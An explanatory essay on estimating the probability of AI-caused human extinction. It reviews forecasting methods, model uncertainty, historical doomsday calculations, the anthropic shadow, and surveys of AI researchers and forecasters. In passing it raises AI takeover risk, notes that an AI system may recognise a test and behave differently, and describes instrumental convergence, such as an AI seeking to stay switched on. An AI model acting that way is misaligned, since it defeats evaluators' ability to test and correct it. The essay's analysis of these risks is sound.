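Narayanan and Kapoor would not use any of these reference classes. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction from past cases, deduction from a trusted model, or judgement backed by a good track record. They consider all three inadequate for estimating the risk of human extinction from AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate deduction with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six plaster busts. The rest of the suspect's behaviour is predictable, so Holmes can calculate the odds from the number of busts. Nobody has such a model of AI. Some researchers have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain, but Narayanan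 and Kapoor consider this assumption tenuous, and it doesn't help predict whether people would lose control.

Without a precedent, forecasters are left with judgement. In the 2022 tournament, one forecaster imagined an AI that accidentally wipes out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Another supposed that an AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that such speculation makes a forecaster's hunch better than anyone else's, and they don't think track records do either.

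They argue that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on probability estimates that reasonable people can reject, though they accept that better evidence could one day change this. They do not claim that a unique event can't have a probability.

The usual reply is that anyone who has to choose can't avoid probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this case with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after its launch in 1986. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers had warned against the launch. They had no large statistical trials to cite, only expert judgement about a few observations, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Doing nothing about AI is also a choice that needs a defence. Narayanan and Kapoor defend it by writing that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a probability judgement with no reference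 class.

But a decision only implies that someone's probability is on one side of a threshold. Suppose a homeowner who cares only about the average cost refuses to pay $100 for insurance against a $100,000 loss. The refusal implies that they think the chance of the loss is below 0.1%, but not whether they think it is 0.09% or one in a billion. They may never have considered that question. So a reader can often decide with a much vaguer probability than 10% or 33%.

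### Giving a range

A reader who cannot settle on a single probability can give a range instead of refusing to estimate. The range runs from the lowest figure they could defend to the highest, such as 0.1% to 10%, and its width shows how strong the evidence is. Someone might give a 50% chance of heads both for a coin they have tossed a thousand times and for a stranger's coin that may be loaded, but only the stranger's coin would need a wide range.

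A single number can also mislead when the belief behind it is spread out. Narayanan and Kapoor note that forecasters often have a wide range in mind, while the usual scoring rules reward them for reporting its mean. Suppose a forecaster thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The mean is

(0.01% + 0.1% + 1% + 10%) / 4 ≈ 2.8%

Three of the four figures are far below the mean, and the fourth accounts for almost all of it. Two people could both say 2.8%, one because they are fairly sure of it and the other because they give some weight to 10%. An argument against the 10% should lower the second person's estimate much more than the first's.

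A numerical range is clearer than a word like "optimist", which people apply to very different probabilities. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would have used that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower.

A range may not settle a decision. If a safety measure is worthwhile only when the risk is above 1%, a reader whose range is 0.1% to 10% still doesn't know whether to support it, and needs either a best guess within the range or a policy that works across all of it. The end points need reasons as much as a single number does. Widening the range to 0% to 100% ensures that it can't be wrong but makes it useless. Its lower end can never rise, because evidence can't move a probability that starts at exactly zero.

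### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated risk can be wrong because the calculation is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for this, which is called model uncertainty. When experts calculate the risk of a catastrophe, their figure applies only if their argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

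P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose experts put a risk at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance of a serious flaw in their argument and, if there is one, a 1% risk of catastrophe. The reader's probability should be

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000101

The reader's total is about 1 in 9,900, or 101 times the experts' figure, and 99% of it comes from the possible flaw. If the experts refined their estimate to one in a billion, the total would barely change. A second team could lower it a great deal by checking the argument.

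A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that top journals give. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate must be higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

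Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, since nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 through an error of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Someone makes an error of model when they apply the right general theory but leave out something that matters.

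An estimate of one in a million can rise much further than it can fall, so allowing for a flaw in the argument tends to raise it, even though the flaw could also mean that the experts had overstated the risk. Very high estimates fall when we make the same allowance, and keeping one at 99.99% requires near certainty that the argument contains no mistake. If Yampolskiy, who gives that figure, allowed a 10% chance that his argument was flawed and a 10% risk in that case, his probability would fall to about 91%.

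The correction also applies to sceptics. A reader who accepted the case for AI as a normal technology could get Carlsmith's 5% down to about 0.2%. If they allow a 10% chance that this case is flawed, and return to 5% if it is, they get

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.68%

This is still low, but it is more than three times their original figure.

Ord and colleagues argue that the method doesn't make dropping a pencil dangerous, even though nobody can prove with certainty that it won't destroy the world. They reason that no plausible mechanism connects pencils with the end of the world, so refusing to drop one seems just as likely to cause it, and the two risks cancel out. AI is different because there are plausible mechanisms by which it could end the world, even if each is disputed.

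The weak point of the method is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to give it. The reader still needs a starting probability for a situation the experts' argument doesn't cover, which was the original problem. The formula is still useful because it separates a figure experts have calculated from one somebody has guessed, and the guess often matters more.

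### Two doomsday questions that physics could answer

In 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. The heat could make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy they released could make more of them fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, estimated that this was very unlikely. But by the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, no one had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), nobody could therefore call ignition impossible. Bethe, however, said in an interview reported in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) that he had been completely certain the air would not ignite, and had worried only that the bomb might fizzle.

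The year after the test, Teller and two colleagues explained the reasoning in a secret report. A fire in the air can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation carries it away. They calculated both rates and found that the loss was always greater, so the fire would die out. For the rate of fusion, they used a generous guess based on the size of the nuclei. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure the rate and found that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed, so the margin of safety was wider.

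The probability often quoted from this episode is much less reliable than the physics. In a 1959 article, the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped if the chance of disaster had exceeded about "three in one million". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes that wording. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times lower. Bethe later wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had been no chance at all.

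In 1954, the same laboratory underestimated the yield of its Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb. The designers expected 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15 because their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues use the case to show that model errors happen even when serious scientists understand the underlying theory and know the stakes.

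Particle colliders raised similar fears half a century later. One was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State might create a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists had a strong argument against this, because cosmic rays have been causing comparable collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One team used such evidence to put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation.

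However, its argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far more than the calculated risk. Five years after the collider started, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark published an objection in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*. They argued that the Earth could have survived by luck, since nobody would be left to make observations on the unlucky planets. They calculated a new limit that avoided this problem, and it was even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year.

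The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider was that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered this fear with a series of arguments, each of which would still work if the previous one failed. Several theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, in which case the Earth would already have trapped black holes made by cosmic rays and survived them. If black holes neither evaporated nor stayed charged, any kind able to destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

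If three arguments each had a 1% chance of being wrong, and their errors were independent, the chance that all of them were wrong would be one in a million. Arguments that draw on the same physics can fail together, so the real chance is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, though he and Giddings had published no figure. No human argument is that reliable. Ord and colleagues thought it would be bold to assume that the chance of a flaw was even as low as 1 in 10,000, and they called for more analysis. The collider ran without destroying the Earth, as nearly everyone had expected, including people who thought the risk too high to take.

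In 1946, physicists compared energy gained with energy lost and could show that the air wouldn't burn even if each unknown had its most dangerous plausible value. Nobody can do the same for an AI takeover, because nobody knows which quantity to calculate or what its safe limit would be. Collisions like those in a collider have also happened countless times in nature, and astronomers can look at the results, but we know of no case where superintelligence has arisen. Testing is harder too, because an AI system, unlike nitrogen, may recognise a test and behave differently, and companies keep replacing the system that safety researchers have just studied.

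### What our survival so far can show

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that humanity's record of survival, which many people find reassuring, is poor evidence of safety even from natural disasters. Nobody can find a catastrophe in their own past that left no survivors. The paper calls these unobservable histories the anthropic shadow and argues that they make the past look safer than it was.

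The main example from Ćirković and colleagues is easiest to follow with 1,000 planets. Each has a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption, and intelligent life survives such an eruption 10% of the time. On average, 500 planets escape an eruption, and intelligent life survives on 50 of the other 500. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true rate of 50% is 5.5 times as high. If an eruption always killed everyone, no survivors would ever find one in their history, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have no confidence in historical estimates of the risk of events that would certainly kill everyone.

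Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that this calculation assumes a known rate of eruptions and works out what survivors would see, whereas real survivors have to infer the rate from what they see. Their survival is also evidence that the rate is low, because safe planets produce more survivors than dangerous ones. Thomas shows that this evidence lowers the estimate by exactly as much as the shadow would raise it, so a long historical record is a fair guide to the rate.

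Thomas compares the survivor to someone who tosses a coin many times to find out whether it is biased, while a dog watches and sometimes barks at heads. This time the dog never barks, which suggests few heads, but the person has already counted the heads and so learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence. Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from a safe distance. Unlike us, the Martian could have seen life on Earth end. But Thomas sees no reason for the Martian and us to reach different conclusions if we have the same record.

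A small calculation shows the effect. In the discussion under Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post about Thomas's paper, one commenter supposes that the chance of a fatal eruption in each period is equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 10. After one period without an eruption, the probability of the more dangerous figure is

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 36%

Survival has lowered the probability from 50%. If the anthropic shadow were complete, the probability would have stayed at 50%. The commenters found that this result follows if observers compare themselves only with others at the same stage of history, but they knew of nobody who had argued for doing so.

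Thomas seems to be right about this, and he makes the same criticism of Tegmark and Bostrom's work on colliders. If he is correct, they fixed a flaw that didn't exist. Their published correction to a safety argument may itself need correcting, which is a good example of model uncertainty.

Humanity's survival is strong evidence about old dangers. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall used it to put an upper bound on the risk from natural causes. Our species is about 200,000 years old. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending it each year, the probability of lasting this long would be about one in a million, so the yearly risk is almost certainly lower. The researchers also tested whether the anthropic shadow would undermine this result, and in most of their models it made little difference.

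But none of those 200,000 years included a superintelligent machine, so they aren't evidence of what one would do. The years since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 are hardly more informative. Even if Hubinger's average rate of about 1.05% a year had applied to all four of them, humanity would have had a 96% chance of surviving, and he thinks the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet. Our survival is weak evidence about AI because we have barely been exposed to the danger, and this holds whether or not the anthropic shadow is real.

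### A starting range for Hubinger's claim

A reader can use the two opposed reference classes to set a starting range for the rewritten question. Suppose that superintelligence carries the 1% risk of the major-invention class if it acts like a tool and the 93% risk of the successor-species class if it acts like a competitor. The reader then has to judge how likely it is to arrive by September 2036 and, if it does, how likely it is to act like a competitor. The table uses three sets of made-up answers and ignores any risk from weaker systems.

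| Answers | Arrives by 2036 | Acts like a competitor | Risk if it arrives | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Middle | 30% | 5% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| High | 50% | 20% | 19% | 9.7% |

The overall figures are probably too high for the 2036 deadline, because an AI that arrived in 2035 could take more than a year to kill everyone. The 93% also rests on a disputed reading of human evolution, and replacing it with 30% would cut the high answer to about 3%. Hubinger's "more than 10%" lies just above the top of this range. To accept it, a reader using these two classes would need a more pessimistic figure than the high answers give for superintelligence's arrival or its behavior.

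It helps to write down the range, with the reasons for each end, before looking at experts' estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that published medians can anchor later forecasters, leading them to adjust those numbers slightly instead of making their own estimates. A reader who starts with the experts' numbers could do the same.

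## Reading expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

A reader who has written down a starting range can now compare it with the experts' estimates. The medians in the main surveys run from 0.38% to 25%. Part of that gap is real disagreement, but the surveys also differed in their questions and respondents, and some groups consisted mostly of people who had already taken a side.

### The main estimates

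The most recent figures in the table below come from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the panel new questions in each wave, and the ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit for existential risk leaders asked attendees to estimate the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published.

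Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, has surveyed ordinary AI researchers four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey, which the group ran in 2024 and published in 2026. Reports put the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10%, up from 5%, although AI Impacts' own summary gives no median. Even if the reports are right, the estimate may not have doubled. AI Impacts notes that one of its questions, about people's inability to control AI, already had a median of 10% in 2022 and 2023, and the new figure may be for that same question.

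| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, Forecasting Research Institute panel | May to June 2026 | AI directly causes the deaths of over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) | Not in the summary |
| 59 existential-risk specialists | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | Middle half from 14% to 50% |
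| 1,580 AI researchers, AI Impacts | 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | Reportedly 10% | Not in the summary |
| 2,778 AI researchers, Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | 5% or 10%, depending on the question | 0% to 100% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | June to October 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | See below |
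| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | June to October 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | See below |

Among the tournament's experts and superforecasters, the middle 90% of forecasts for extinction from AI ranged from less than one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

Only the tournament forecasters estimated the probability of the outcome in Hubinger's claim, and their deadline was much later. The specialists' 25% includes nuclear war, pandemics and futures in which people survive but are not in control. The panel's 10% covers only outcomes with hundreds of millions of deaths, but most of humanity could survive them.

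The institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for the catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, but it compares all three groups on a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The superforecasters' median was 70%, the experts' 62% and the public's 35%. Superforecasters were therefore more pessimistic than experts about this event, although in 2022 they had thought extinction from AI far less likely than experts did. They can give low figures for extinction while still expecting AI to do serious harm, because they seem to doubt that the harm would keep growing until nobody was left.

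Both groups also gave even odds that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035. For the median expert, this implies roughly a 31% chance by then (0.62 × 0.5). Forecasters most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack. Some thought disasters of this size would push governments to impose protections before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

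### Who answers surveys of AI researchers

A survey misleads if people with certain opinions are more likely to reply. AI Impacts sent its 2023 survey to about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 replied. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main professional association, declined to take part after reading the questions, many of which he thought came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If enough sceptics did the same, the published median would be too high.

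Grace replied that few people could have done so. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Around 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the final page. AI Impacts also gave people who declined the 2024 survey a way to explain why. Two of the 12 who did objected to the effects they expected such research to have, but 12 responses are too few to show how common that objection is.

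It is possible to work out how much bias would be needed to change the result. Half of the respondents gave a probability of at least 5%. Suppose researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues. Each of them should then count for half as much, and the true share would be

(0.5 / 2) / (0.5 / 2 + 0.5) ≈ 33%

The median AI researcher would put the chance of something like extinction below 5%, but a third of researchers would put it at 5% or higher.

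Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about a tenth of non-respondents might have declined the survey because of their opinions. If all of them would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents think like the respondents, the share answering at least 5% would fall only from 50% to about 46%. Grace is therefore right that refusals on this scale would make little difference.

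Even if every researcher who didn't reply thinks the risk is zero, about 1,200 respondents, or 6% of everyone AI Impacts wrote to, gave extinction or similarly severe disempowerment a probability of at least 10%. This is enough to refute the claim that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously, but not to establish what the typical researcher thinks. Grace gives refuting that claim as one of her main reasons for running the survey.

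Dietterich also objected that some questions asked researchers to assume someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task. The question about how good or bad such a machine would be for humanity does make this assumption, and its median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%. But the questions about extinction or disempowerment didn't make it, and their medians were 5% or 10%, so the assumption can't explain the 5%.

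Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invited "baseless speculation" without specifying how AI would cause extinction. Naming a mechanism would make the question easier to reason about, but it might not lower the answers, since respondents gave higher ones to the only version that named a cause, people's inability to control AI.

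Other critics looked at who was invited and who paid for the survey. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her own invitation and suspected that busy senior people often do the same, which would give junior researchers more weight in the results. In 2023, AI Impacts expanded from two publication venues to six and found similar opinions among researchers from the new ones. But all six were general AI venues, so this result doesn't answer Mitchell's point about ethics researchers.

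AI Impacts has received money from funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, said that some people in AI are uncomfortable with the movement's influence on the agenda. Grace replied that much of the survey's money went to paying respondents $50 each, to make bias less likely, and that such work is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anyone. Her reply is a good answer to the suspicion that someone adjusted the results, but it is less helpful on the choice of subject, because a funder who worries about extinction will pay for surveys about extinction even if the researchers run them honestly.

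Grace's best evidence against the charge that activists biased the results comes from respondents who had barely thought about the issue. The survey asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than people, and only 10.3% chose the highest answer, "a great deal". Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median probability given for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

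However, the same result makes the 5% less reliable as a forecast. "A little" meant that the subject had come up in conversation a few times. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had carefully analyzed the risk, and their own answers suggest that many were giving a first impression. The 5% still shows that the worry extends well beyond a small circle of campaigners.

### What researchers worry about most

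In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) sorts 3,718 written answers into categories.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
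| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, and they offer the 3.4% as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives. The figure is the share of people who named extinction as their greatest worry, so we can learn almost nothing from it about how likely they think extinction is. A researcher could think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

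The existential risk category is also narrow. Related answers went under "alignment and control", "advanced AI", "safety" or "disempowerment". Adding these to existential risk gives 12%, which is an upper limit because some answers belong to more than one category. At least 88% of the answers were about something else, such as bias, hype, privacy or the power of a few companies, so it is wrong to describe most AI researchers as preoccupied with extinction.

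The surveys agree more than their headlines suggest. In the London survey, 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that 68% thought good outcomes from machines that outperform people at every task were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists, about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

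Each team has criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues say that asking researchers for predictions treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. Grace objects that the London survey had a response rate of only 4%, against 15% for hers. Of the 99,516 people the London team wrote to, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 4,260 (4%) ended up in the final dataset. The team reports the 7.6% figure, which is the fairer one to compare with Grace's 15%, because hers counts everyone who entered any answer. The London team offered no payment and acknowledges that people interested in its questions were probably more likely to reply.

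Surveys about policy need the same care, because people can support a policy for different reasons. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could favour this because they think the risk of extinction is 50%, because they think it is 1%, or because they are worried about unemployment.

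The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* draws on a survey of 111 national security experts, conducted with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), also from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. A former official who would accept a risk of no more than 1 in 10,000 could be in that majority even if they estimated the risk at only 1 in 10,000.

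### Communities and careers

The 59 specialists gave the highest median in the table, but organisers had also selected them more strongly for concern than any other group. None of them answered below 5%, whereas half of the tournament's superforecasters put extinction from AI at 0.38% or less, though the two groups were asked different questions. People who think existential risk is negligible have little reason to attend a summit on it, so their views are probably underrepresented among the specialists.

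A researcher objected online that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent members of the group, and then presented the poll as the views of the field's leaders. One of the organisers accepted that the guests shared a concern about existential risk, but thought that many had answered before reading the memos. The answers still ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine of the 59 respondents gave at least 70%.

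Some of the specialists were also answering different questions. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and the chance of permanent disempowerment much higher, but did not think disempowerment would necessarily be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The 25% is therefore poor support for Hubinger's claim, even for a reader who trusts the specialists completely.

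The specialists could still be right despite this selection, since people may join such a community because they have examined the arguments and found them convincing. In another survey of AI experts, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. They might have worried more if they had known the arguments, but it is just as possible that people who already worry look for the arguments.

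Career choices can also skew surveys of company researchers toward optimism. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone may refuse to build it, or resign as Coxon did, and so not be surveyed. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI. Believing in very powerful AI seems to make some people eager and others afraid. In the same study, researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across the board, was inevitable were more likely than those who did not to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% compared with 1%).

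Superforecasters prove themselves on short-term questions, most of which are about things that change slowly or rarely happen. A forecaster who usually expects little change will do well on these questions, but that habit could be a serious handicap when a technology moves unusually fast.

### The 2022 tournament and its first results

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether superforecasters and experts could persuade each other. The 169 participants included experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They answered 172 questions, some about the next two years and others reaching to 2100, and exchanged arguments in writing.

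The organisers of the 2022 tournament couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they paid bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting what other participants would forecast. They hoped that skill at predicting other people's forecasts might be a sign of reliability before the outcomes were known. The participants with the most skill at this gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is only weak evidence for the lower figures, since knowing what others think is different from knowing what AI will do.

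The tournament's experts were not a random sample of their professions. According to the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. One commenter suggested that experts willing to spend months debating existential risks with strangers may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Nobody tested this, but it is a reason not to treat the 3% median for extinction from AI as the opinion of AI experts in general.

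Participants who gave high probabilities for AI disasters also tended to give high probabilities for disasters from nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Knowledge of AI alone would not explain that. Some people may see the world as more fragile than others do, so their answers about AI may partly reflect temperament. Participants could also have reasoned that AI makes the other dangers worse.

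Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions that were known by mid-2025. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what happened on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

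| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On average, experts had given the actual results two and a half times the probability that superforecasters had. This is weaker evidence for the experts' view of extinction than it may appear, because better language models explain all four results, which makes them closer to one independent result than four.

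Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both climate technology and AI, perhaps because people who devote their careers to a technology tend to expect a lot from it. That tendency happened to make their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' in AI, where progress sped up.

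Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than they would have by simply predicting no change, or by predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts and slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but there was no sign that it was more accurate than predicting a continued trend.

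The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and the probabilities people gave for long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With only 38 questions, few of them about AI, the test could have missed a modest correlation. For now, neither those who are more worried nor those who are less worried can claim that the better forecasters agree with them.

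The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If it happens, the superforecasters will have been badly wrong about the speed of AI, though the answer won't show whether such a system would kill anyone.

### What AI researchers know about the future

Building AI systems and predicting what they will do to the world are different skills. Grace and colleagues note that their own respondents are experts in AI research but may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect how AI develops.

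Even on technical questions, experts' forecasts can be inconsistent. The 2023 survey asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked another group the same about every occupation. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, because an occupation consists of tasks. Yet the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The questions that came before each one may explain part of the gap, but a difference of 69 years suggests that the respondents didn't have firm views about the timing.

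Their views can also change quickly. The forecast for every task was 2060 in the 2022 survey and had moved 13 years closer a year later. Part of that change was a reasonable response to new evidence, since ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. But surveys of AI researchers therefore go out of date quickly, and both the London survey and the fourth AI Impacts survey are from 2024.

Technical knowledge still matters. A person who trains models is well placed to judge whether current methods can produce reliable aims, how easily a system could hide a dangerous ability and how fast capabilities are growing. The tournament is weak evidence for this, since progress in AI surprised the experts less than it surprised the superforecasters. Technical knowledge helps much less with the later steps towards extinction, such as how governments respond to an AI accident and how many people survive a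 pandemic.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite work in the sociology of technology that predicts that people closest to a technology will be more uncertain about it than people one step removed. They read the wide range of worries in their survey as support for this. But researchers can have different worries without each being uncertain, and O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what they feared, not how sure they were. The idea is better treated as a reason to ask individual experts for a range as well as a single number.

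A p(doom) estimate covers every step from today's models to human extinction, and hardly anyone is an expert on more than one or two of them. It makes sense to ask each kind of expert about the steps they know. AI researchers can help judge whether superintelligence could exist by 2036 and what goals it might have. Computer security specialists are better placed to judge whether it could get into power grids or laboratories, and the retired officers and officials in the national security survey have seen how governments act in a crisis. A panel of virologists and disaster specialists would probably tell us more about the last step in Hubinger's claim, the death of every human being, than another thousand AI researchers would.

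## Deciding whether expert disagreement is a sign of danger

Experts disagree about AI even when a reader asks each of them only about the steps they know. Some people reason that if the people who build AI can't settle whether it will kill everyone, it must be dangerous. Others take the disagreement as permission to ignore the experts altogether. Both groups treat the disagreement as evidence, so a reader can ask what conclusion it supports.

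### A test for disagreement

Expert disagreement is evidence of danger only if it is more likely when a technology is dangerous than when it is safe. How much it should change a belief depends on the likelihood ratio, which here is the probability of disagreement if the technology is dangerous divided by the probability of disagreement if it is safe. Suppose a reader starts with a 2% probability of catastrophe and thinks experts would disagree about a dangerous AI 95% of the time. If they would disagree about a safe one only 20% of the time, the ratio is 4.75 and the probability of catastrophe rises to 8.8%. If they would disagree about a safe one 80% of the time, the ratio is about 1.2 and the probability rises only to 2.4%.

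The case for the larger ratio comes from ordinary engineering. The builders of a lift can point to its cable strength, its load and its tested brakes, and no group of lift engineers thinks it will kill everyone in the building. If AI were equally safe and well understood, its builders could settle the disagreement by showing their calculations, as physicists did in 1946 when they showed that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

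The case for the smaller ratio is that new technologies divide experts whether or not they turn out to be harmful. In the 1970s, molecular biologists argued about whether moving genes between organisms might create new diseases, and paused some experiments. Laboratories have now done such work routinely for decades without causing the epidemics some biologists feared. Since advanced AI is also unprecedented, we should expect experts to argue about it even if it is harmless.

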